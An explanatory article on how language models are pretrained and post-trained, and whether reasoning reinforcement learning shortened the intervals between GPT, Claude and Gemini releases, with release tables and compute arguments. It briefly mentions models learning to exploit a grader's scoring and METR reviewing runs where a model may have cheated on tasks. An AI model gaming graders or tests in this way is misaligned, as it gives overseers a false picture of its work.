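# Why post-training and reasoning reinforcement learning shortened the intervals between AI model releases

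## How a language model is trained, and at which points a developer can release one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and sell access to them under the names GPT, Claude and Gemini. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine its predictions and that training adjusts. A developer releases a model by fixing one set of weights and giving users access to the model that uses them.

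Until 2024, a new flagship model usually meant that the developer had trained a new set of weights from scratch, and flagships came a year or more apart. From late 2024, developers got large gains by training their existing models further, especially on problems with checkable answers, and new versions began to arrive every two or three months. Whether the further training caused the shorter intervals depends on the stages a model goes through before release, because a developer can repeat some of them far more easily than others.

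### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer gathers a large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

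Commercial developers publish little about their training runs, so the best example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes the models' training data and intermediate results along with their weights. It trained the version with 7 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens of text, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Ai2 then trained it on a second mixture of 100 billion tokens and extended the amount of text it can take in at once to about 65,000 tokens.

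Pretraining produces the base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question or respond with four more, because lists of questions are common in the training text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many later techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from the one simple process of pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the work in a similar way. Pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software (the "harness", which lets a model use tools and run commands) lets the model apply it. If this is right, the base model limits what later training can achieve, though neither author estimates that limit.

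### Post-training

Post-training is all the training a developer applies to a base model. Lambert (2026) sorts it into three methods in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but on a much smaller set of examples that show good answers to requests, and it learns the format of a helpful reply. In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI first trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people would prefer, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model. Ai2 used about 260,000 pairs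 for the conversational version of Olmo 3 7B.

The third method, reasoning reinforcement learning (RL), matters most here. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and training rewards it for final answers that can be verified as correct. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely known model trained this way.

A simplified step of this training starts with a problem such as "Add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 40 that are divisible by 3." The model generates eight rollouts, each a complete attempt with its reasoning and a final answer. They differ because the program picks each token partly at random. Two rollouts reach the correct answer, 273. The other six reach wrong answers; one leaves out 39 and gets 234. A checker, which can be a few lines of code, compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a score of 1 or 0. The average score is 0.25, so the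 correct rollouts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm then shifts the weights to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more probable, in proportion to 0.75, and those in the wrong rollouts less probable, in proportion to 0.25, before moving to the next problem. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Ai2 used a variant of it on about 105,000 prompts.

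Habits such as checking an intermediate result become more likely over thousands of problems because they appear more often in rollouts that succeed, even though no one labels which steps of the reasoning were good. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the weights do not change. The model can therefore learn only from problems it solves some but not all of the time. This is one reason a stronger base model helps, and it means the developer needs harder problems as the model improves.

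The method needs checkable answers because the score is its only information about right and wrong. A maths answer or a program with a set of tests takes very little effort to score, and fluency does not raise the score of a wrong answer. An essay or a research plan has no stored answer to compare with, so developers have another language model grade it. Lambert says current training relies heavily on such graders outside the checkable fields. But training against a grader can teach a model to produce whatever the grader scores highly, good or not. The results so far are consistent with these limits. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology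 Review.

Rollouts can take a long time. On one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, the median rollout took 7 minutes for maths and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering, according to figures shown by Lambert.

### Many products from one base model

Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a complete, working model that the developer can release or continue training months later. One base model can yield several products because post-training changes a copy and leaves the saved original intact.

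*Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines of Olmo 3 7B models that start from the same base model. Ai2 optimised "Think" for explicit reasoning and "Instruct" for conversation, and trained "RL-Zero" by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers 13 checkpoints from this family: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero variants for different kinds of problem.

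A developer can also continue reinforcement learning after releasing a model and then release the improved version. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the final reinforcement learning runs for the larger Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion weights, took about five days. After releasing the model in November 2025, Ai2 resumed its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (the processors that do the training) and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, less than a month after the original. In a statement that VentureBeat quotes, Ai2 described the change as extra passes over the same reinforcement learning dataset. Data Phoenix lists gains of more than 5 points on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, 4 points on a set of logic puzzles and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. Olmo 3.1 Think is a clear example of a point release, which raises a minor version number or otherwise updates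 an existing line of models.

More reinforcement learning does not always improve reasoning. Anyone can continue training a model whose weights are public, and an outside group, AIML-TUDA, did so with the smaller Think model. Its *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* adds roughly one more pass of reinforcement learning, 1,850 steps with the recipe unchanged. The group reports better instruction following and safety, but reasoning only "held steady". Extra reinforcement learning did improve the larger model's mathematics, and the version number rose by 0.1 in both cases.

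Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small, cheap one, and in 2026 it also became a way to build flagship models. Lambert describes recipes in which a developer makes several copies of a model, post-trains each in a different field, and then distils them all into a single final model. Xiaomi introduced this method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and Lambert says DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models also use it.

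The other technique is to use more answer-time compute, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Answer-time compute is the computation a developer or user uses when the model answers, for example on longer reasoning, rather than during training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses the two charts with which OpenAI introduced o1. One shows accuracy on AIME problems rising with training compute, and the other shows it rising with answer-time compute. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation, and a steady climb in accuracy can hide a steep rise in computation. A developer can therefore raise a model's test scores without training it further, and an outsider who sees only the scores may not be able to tell.

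### Testing before release

Developers test a model for safety between the last checkpoint and the release. They check whether it will help with serious crimes, whether it behaves deceptively, and how far it could act without supervision. Outside groups also run tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, first has to get access to the model, find software in which it works properly and try it on a small set of tasks. It then does about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because infrastructure breaks and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR often publishes after a release, so its testing does not delay every model. Still, a careful test takes about as long after three weeks of extra training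 as after a year of it, so it takes up a much larger share of the interval when releases come every two months.

### Three measures of progress

Developers choose version numbers for marketing reasons, and the numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Three measures are better guides, and each applies to a different part of the process.

Log-perplexity, which also goes by the name of pretraining loss, is a base model's average error in predicting held-out text, meaning text that was not in its training data. Lower is better. Suppose the text is "Cats sleep all day", each word is one token, and the model gives the four words that actually occur these (invented) probabilities:

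| Word | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| sleep | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| all | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| day | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The last column adds up to about 4.61, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 1.15. A better base model might give "Cats" 0.20 and "sleep" 0.50, with the rest unchanged, for a log-perplexity of 0.80. In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

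Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that log-perplexity does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. That makes it useful here, because if it barely changes between two releases while the later model solves much harder problems, the improvement probably came from something other than a better base model. It is also the measure's main limitation, because log-perplexity alone cannot show how capable the finished product is. Comparisons between companies are shaky too, because scores also vary with the dataset and with how a developer splits text into tokens, an objection raised by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

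The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one scale; Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number as 41. A plain average would not work, since different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI borrows a method from school examinations instead, with the underlying statistics in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Wherever models have taken the same tests, their results show which tests are harder, and a model ranks higher if it does well on hard ones. In the formula that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives, the expected score is

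1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness with which scores rise on that benchmark. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. On a steep benchmark of difficulty 145.4, the puzzle test ARC-AGI, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two scores set the scale for all other models. The calculation does not use release dates, so a speed-up in the index is not built into the method. However, each score has a margin of uncertainty, and the difference between two models released weeks apart may well be smaller than that margin.

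A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes. This figure indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long o3 spends on them, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One of the measure's designers, in a note for METR (2026), rejects the common reading that o3 could work alone for 110 minutes.

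A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The choice of tasks is a more awkward problem for judging post-training. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Reasoning RL works best on that sort of task, so a rising time horizon may overstate how much a model has improved at other work. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and models did worse where the work called for judgment.

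These measures make it possible to ask separately whether post-training or something else shortened the intervals between releases, and whether the models that now arrive every few months are real advances or much the same as their predecessors.

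## What release dates show, and what they cannot show

OpenAI took 469 days to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 467 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. In the second period, it released six other flagship models.

The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-3 was a new model trained from scratch, while GPT-5.1 was a point release. OpenAI also updated its flagships between generations before September 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so a count that includes the later updates has to include these as well.

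The table below lists releases of each developer's best general-purpose model, whatever its version number. It excludes cheaper models, models for one purpose such as coding, and slower "pro" versions. A preview counts as a release, so the same model's later full release is not counted again. The Anthropic entries from May 2025 are all Opus models, and the Google entries up to Gemini 4 are all Pro models.

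| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | |
| | GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 |
| | GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | 30 Nov 2022 | 916 |
| | GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 104 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 Nov 2023 | 237 |
| | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 |
| | o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 122 |
| | GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 168 |
| | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 48 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 |
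| | GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 14 Mar 2023 | |
| | Claude 2 | 11 Jul 2023 | 119 |
| | Claude 2.1 | 21 Nov 2023 | 133 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 4 Mar 2024 | 104 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 108 |
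| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 249 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 16 Apr 2026 | about 70 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 15 to 45 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 54 to 84 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 39 to 68 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13 Dec 2023 | |
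| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2024 | 118 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 Feb 2025 | 302 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 48 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 238 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 236 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Oct to Nov 2026 | all within 36 days of Argon |

Most of the OpenAI dates from 2023 on come from endoflife.date's volunteer-maintained list, *OpenAI API models*. It lacks o1-preview and GPT-4.5, whose dates come from AI News Today. The dates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol match those in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The Gemini dates up to Argon come from Google's changelog for developers and mark when outside developers could first use each model. Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the dates for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Willison's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the date for Opus 5. The date for Opus 4.7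 is inferred from Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, which puts GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model.

### How much the intervals shortened

The median interval between OpenAI's model releases fell from 237 days before September 2024 to 77 days since, with each interval assigned to the period in which it ended. The later median is still 77 days without the two reasoning models, o1-preview and o3.

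OpenAI did not speed up all at once. Its first five release intervals from September 2024 on have a median of 113 days, and the six that ended in December 2025 or later have a median of 66 days. If reasoning RL caused the shortening, it took more than a year to have its full effect, or something else also contributed.

Anthropic's median fell by much less, from 114 days to about 74. The uncertain dates in 2026 hardly matter to that figure. Anthropic was already releasing a better model every three to four months in 2023, well before anyone sold a reasoning model, and the longest interval in its record, 249 days, came just after September 2024. (It did put out an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, but under the old name. Counting it would split the 249 days almost exactly in half.)

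Google's Pro line did not speed up. The only interval before September 2024 available for comparison was 118 days, while the five intervals from then to Gemini 4 Argon have a median of 236 days. *从“交卷”到“交差”*, an essay in the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, dates Argon to late September, which would shorten the last interval by about two weeks and change little.

Over the same months, Google released models in its cheaper Flash line much faster. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash 63 days later, 3.7 Flash 23 days after that, and 3.8 Flash after another 20. But Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June launch, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), and Google's log lists no new Pro model between February and October. Competition alone does not easily explain why Google's small models sped up while its large ones slowed down, since both lines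 faced the same rivals in the same year.

### How the count changes the result

The size of the change depends heavily on what counts as a release.

| What counts | Median before September 2024 | Median since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: best general-purpose model | 237 days | 77 days |
| OpenAI: every language model since March 2023 | 71 days | 26 days |
| Anthropic: best general-purpose model, then Opus | 114 days | about 74 days |
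| Google: Pro line, with Gemini 4 as one release | 118 days (one interval) | 236 days |
| Google: Pro line, with Gemini 4 as four releases | 118 days (one interval) | about 70 days |

The wider OpenAI count includes small models, coding models and cybersecurity models, and treats launches on the same day as one. endoflife.date lists OpenAI language model releases on 30 separate days between September 2024 and November 2026, which lowers the median interval to 26 days. Including small models such as GPT-4o mini also lowers the median for the earlier period. By either count, OpenAI's intervals are now roughly a third of what they were.

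The shortening nearly disappears when only whole version numbers are counted. GPT-3 came 469 days after GPT-2, GPT-4 came 1,020 days after that, GPT-5 another 877 and GPT-6 another 392. New GPT generations still come more than a year apart, and most of the extra releases fall between them.

Counting only models named "Opus" exaggerates the speed-up, because it leaves out the two Sonnets that were Anthropic's best models between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4. That count shows a gap of 444 days between those two Opus models, then a new Opus about every ten weeks, which looks like a sixfold speed-up. Anthropic launched a more powerful model, Claude Fable 5, soon after Opus 4.8, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls Opus Anthropic's "once-flagship" line. A count that switched to Fable at that point would leave out Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

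Google's median interval between releases depends on whether the Gemini 4 models count as one release or several. Google presents Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon as models "for different kinds of work", according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, so they look like variants of one release. But Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that Google will send all requests for Argon to Carbon from 15 December 2026, only two months after Argon's full release. In that respect, Carbon is a successor to Argon. Both readings are defensible, and one gives a median more than three times the other.

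Some dated releases also involve no new model. OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025 and said that it "uses the same underlying model as o3", with more time to think, which means more compute per answer. In early 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 without a release by shortening its thinking time and then partly restoring it. A single version number can also have several release dates. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, opened it to paying developers in April, replaced it in May and again in June, and declared a stable version 12 days later.

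The number of developers also distorts industry-wide counts, because more entrants would shorten the average gap between releases even if nobody worked faster. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) collected 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between consecutive releases, regardless of developer, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Eight developers that each released a model every 64 days, evenly staggered, would produce the same 8-day gap.

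Segreto accordingly attributes the industry figure largely to more companies releasing models, but judging by his own numbers, this seems to explain less of the recent trend than he allows. From 2024 to 2026, the industry gap shrank by a factor of 3.6, while Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days to 29, a factor of 4, and OpenAI's from 103 to 35, a factor of about 3. The two leaders sped up about as much as the industry did. However, Google's average gap widened in 2026, and by July Meta had gone fifteen months without a frontier language model.

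Segreto's 35-day interval for OpenAI in 2026 is also about half the figure in the table of releases for that year, because he counts more models as flagships. Anyone who quotes a release interval has to say which models it covers.

### Competition, investors and smaller steps

Developers have commercial reasons to release models more often. Axios noted that GPT-5.5 came a week after Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 appeared within a week.

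Training a model of this kind takes longer than a few days, so a developer that releases one within a week of a rival's launch must already have had it nearly finished. Rivalry can bring a launch forward by days or perhaps weeks, but it can't keep the median interval at 77 days for two years unless the developer also has new models to launch. Launches also coincided long before the intervals shortened, as when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023.

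Competition might still have a slower effect, by leading developers to organise their research around frequent releases. Investors push for that. On Alphabet's earnings call of 22 July 2026, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan said that Google released models less often than some rivals, and Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how it could speed up. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replied that releasing models "almost at a monthly cadence" was part of the plan, according to the transcript from AllMind.

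Pichai also described how the monthly releases would come about. Google was training Gemini 4 as a much larger base model, and it would be "a baseline on top of which you will see us rapidly iterate". This is close to the explanation that post-training shortened the intervals, in which a long wait for the base model is followed by quick improvements to it. It also fits what happened. The Pro line stalled for eight months, and then four Gemini 4 models arrived in quick succession. But Pichai was reassuring shareholders about a late product, and he gave no figures for how long base-model training or post-training takes. He was also imprecise about dates, putting the gap between 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash at six weeks when it was nine by Google's own log.

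Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT who studies AI policy, makes a more direct case for post-training in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. Longpre says that companies now release variants every week or two, "like patches to regular software". In Longpre's account, they use reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, more reasoning time or longer inputs instead of pretraining a new model each time. As an outsider, Longpre can see what companies release but not how long they worked on it. Longpre's list of methods also mixes post-training with extra compute used when a model answers.

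OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, its biggest release of 2026, is less helpful. OpenAI credited years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work on making a model behave as intended), but did not say what each contributed.

The intervals may also have shortened because developers stopped saving up their improvements. Suppose a developer improves its best model slightly every month. Whether it releases those improvements monthly or all together at the end of the year, users end the year with the same model. Segreto attributes part of the recent shortening to this change and points out that it cannot go on for ever: "You can only discover 'ship smaller increments more often' once." Developers sometimes admit that a step is small. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement", according to a headline from The Decoder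 reproduced in PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 surpasses GPT-5.5 in benchmarks*. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the model then led a prominent ranking for about a week before Fable 5 overtook it.

TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (2026; roughly, "From handing in the exam to going through the motions: large models run into 'release inflation'") makes a harsher version of this charge. The author, Xia Qi, argues that releases have become a routine target, that each launch makes much the same claims, and that ordinary users notice less and less difference. The main example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, at a price 20% below its predecessor's. Xia links the timing to OpenAI's finances. The company's operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and Xia argues that a cheaper model helps to show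 investors that costs are under control.

The essay's evidence that the model disappoints comes largely from a single project by one developer, Theo Browne, who had it work for eleven days on rewriting a large piece of software and got no useful progress. The essay also reports that the model was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test. The argument about motive has a bigger problem. The essay reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, stopped over safety and alignment problems, and retrained the model for a month before releasing it as 6.2. A company that only wanted to meet a quota would probably not have skipped a month. The finances may well explain the price and the choice of week, but they do little to explain how OpenAI had a new model ten or eleven weeks after the last one.

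OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing after judging that the model might reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The interval between releases can therefore grow for reasons unrelated to training speed.

### Why the dates fit several causes

Two developers could each release a model every two months for a year, on the same dates, even though only one of them has learned to produce models faster. That developer starts a new round of reinforcement learning after every release and launches the result as soon as it passes its tests. The other finished a long training run in January and releases, one by one, six checkpoints it saved along the way.

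The dates in the table show that OpenAI's intervals became much shorter and Anthropic's somewhat shorter, while Google's shortened only in its cheaper line or if Gemini 4 is counted generously. The dates cannot show why, because testing each explanation requires information that release dates don't include.

If faster post-training is the cause, successive releases should share a base model, and each round of further training should take weeks, while training a new base model takes many months. Checking this requires the start and end dates of training runs, the computation they used, and some way to tell whether two products have the same base model. If every release had a new base model, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

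If competition sets release dates, there should be a delay between finishing a model and launching it, because developers would hold finished models until a rival moved. If they launch as soon as testing ends, rivalry may still explain their effort but not the speed of releases. Ai2, which quickly updated Olmo 3 Think, is a nonprofit, so developers can release models at short intervals without commercial rivals, at least when the update is modest.

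To test whether developers are just releasing smaller improvements more often, researchers must measure how much models improve per year as well as per release. Three times as many releases, each with a third of the improvement, would leave yearly improvement unchanged. If yearly improvement rose, developers did more than divide the same progress among more releases.

A developer with enough computing power could also shorten its intervals by pretraining several base models at once, so a short interval does not prove that a developer skipped pretraining. GPT-4 came out only 104 days after ChatGPT, but it was a new base model that OpenAI had finished training in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT. Measurements of the base models themselves, such as log-perplexity, would help distinguish overlapping pretraining runs from repeated post-training of one model.

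## Why a round of post-training can take less time and compute than a new base model

A developer that wants a better model can pretrain a new base model or give its current one another round of post-training. More post-training is usually quicker because the base model already exists. The developer can load a saved checkpoint, add harder problems and continue reinforcement learning without repeating pretraining.

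In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) of SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, expected Anthropic to update Claude much more often by applying further RL to models it had already released. DeepSeek had just updated its reasoning model R1 this way. Anthropic's median interval between releases did fall, but only from 114 days to about 74.

### What a developer saves

Staff can test the checkpoints of an RL run on the tasks they care about while the run continues. If scores stop rising after a few days, they can end the run and change the training problems. They can also end it once the model is good enough to sell. During pretraining, they can watch log-perplexity fall, but they have to post-train the model before they know how good a product it will make.

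A failed round of post-training also cost much less than a failed base model, at least at first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses illustrative figures of $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. At those prices, ten failed rounds of post-training would cost a tenth as much as pretraining the base model once.

RL also needs less of its computing to happen in one place. A large pretraining run can take up tens of thousands of GPUs at once, while much of the work in RL is generating rollouts, which separate data centres can do. Patel and Kourabi report that at least one developer generates training data on GPUs meant for customers, at hours when they are idle. A team planning another round of RL may therefore not need to wait for the company's largest cluster.

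It is less clear how much calendar time this saves. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic pretrained Mythos, one of its most powerful models, in about two months. If that is typical, the pretraining run took up only a small part of the year or more that used to separate flagship models. Developers probably spent much of the rest deciding what to train. Patel's examples of this research include testing new architectures, data mixtures and training settings. A developer that keeps its base model can skip many of those decisions, which may save more time than skipping the pretraining run.

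### Using one model's solutions to train the next

A reasoning model also produces training data. When it solves a hard problem, the developer gets a worked solution with a verified answer, which may have been expensive to get from a human expert. The pseudonymous writer gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that much of the point of a model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model". In gwern's account, when o1 reaches the right answer after several dead ends, the developer cuts out the dead ends and trains o3 on the clean version, so o3 starts with an approach that o1 found by trial and error.

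gwern was commenting from outside, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o3 this way. DeepSeek did use a similar method within a single project, according to Lambert. It trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and used it to seed the reasoning of R1. After a round of RL on R1, DeepSeek had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning. A final round of RL followed.

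Developers can also reuse practice material. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes companies that build imitation websites on which models learn to click, search and order. A site often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. It can use each site again for later models without paying for it again. Logs of earlier training runs also go into later training.

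A model's correct solutions cover only problems it can already solve. Its successor can learn from them to solve familiar problems more reliably and with less wasted effort, but the developer still needs new problems to extend the successor's abilities.

### Why large steps are cheap only at first

Suppose pretraining a base model takes 100 units of compute and the first round of reasoning RL takes 1. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed that steady gains require multiplying the compute, so developers think in tenfold steps, and each step takes far more compute than the one before.

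| RL compute | Total with pretraining | Rise in the total | Share saved by reusing the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | | 99% |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% | 9% |

The first tenfold increase adds only 9 units of compute, which a developer could free up by postponing a few experiments. The second adds 90 units, nearly as much as training another base model would take, and the third adds 900.

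The last column matters most for release intervals. It compares a developer that already has a base model with a developer that has to train one, assuming both want the same amount of RL. While RL is small relative to pretraining, the developer with the base model avoids nearly all of the combined compute. Once RL takes ten times as much compute as pretraining, having the base model saves only 9%, so reusing it does little to explain shorter release intervals.

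Developers also have to wait longer for enough compute to take each successive step. If the compute available for a model grows fourfold a year, it takes three weeks to grow from 101 to 110 units, about five months to grow from 110 to 200, and about fifteen months to grow from 200 to 1,100.

How many times a developer can increase RL compute tenfold without adding much to the total depends on how much it already uses. By an outside estimate, RL for DeepSeek's R1 took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If pretraining took 100 units, RL took about 20, and a tenfold increase in RL would raise the total from 120 to 300. A developer at that level has therefore already made the tenfold increase that added least to its total compute.

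### The crossover point

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after R1 came out, that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Companies were trying to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, but for the moment the method was both powerful and cheap. Amodei called this a "crossover point".

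Amodei used this argument to explain how DeepSeek could match o1. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, V3, and he wrote that producing R1 from it was "probably very cheap". He expected the number of companies able to produce good reasoning models to fall quickly as everyone spent more.

Amodei had an interest in this conclusion. In the essay, he argues for strict American limits on chip exports to China, and R1 looked like evidence that such limits didn't work. R1 was much weaker evidence against them if it came from a brief period when good reasoning models were cheap. Still, his account of costs doesn't depend on his position on export limits, and outside estimates of R1's training support it.

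The prediction about who could keep up has been less accurate. Patel said in August 2026 that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, had at most 100 to 200 megawatts of computing power each, while Anthropic had several gigawatts. Yet as far as the public could tell, their models were not far behind, even though RL had become expensive at the frontier. Distillation may be part of the reason, because a developer can train on a stronger model's solutions without doing the search that found them.

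While RL took little compute, it also made sense to delay larger base models. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match what previously took $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose this route for GPT-5 because it faced pressure from rivals and a larger model would have taken too long. Larger models generate rollouts more slowly and at greater cost, so every experiment takes longer. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside, but they would explain why a company with growing resources trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor.

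### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

In 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate when reinforcement learning (RL) would stop taking relatively little compute. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year.

Epoch AI's forecast compared RL with the largest training runs of the time, which used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. R1's RL stage had used about 6 × 10^23, or about 170 times less. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in seven to eleven months. Epoch AI concluded that RL would probably catch up by 2026. After that, RL compute would grow no faster than total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might also slow.

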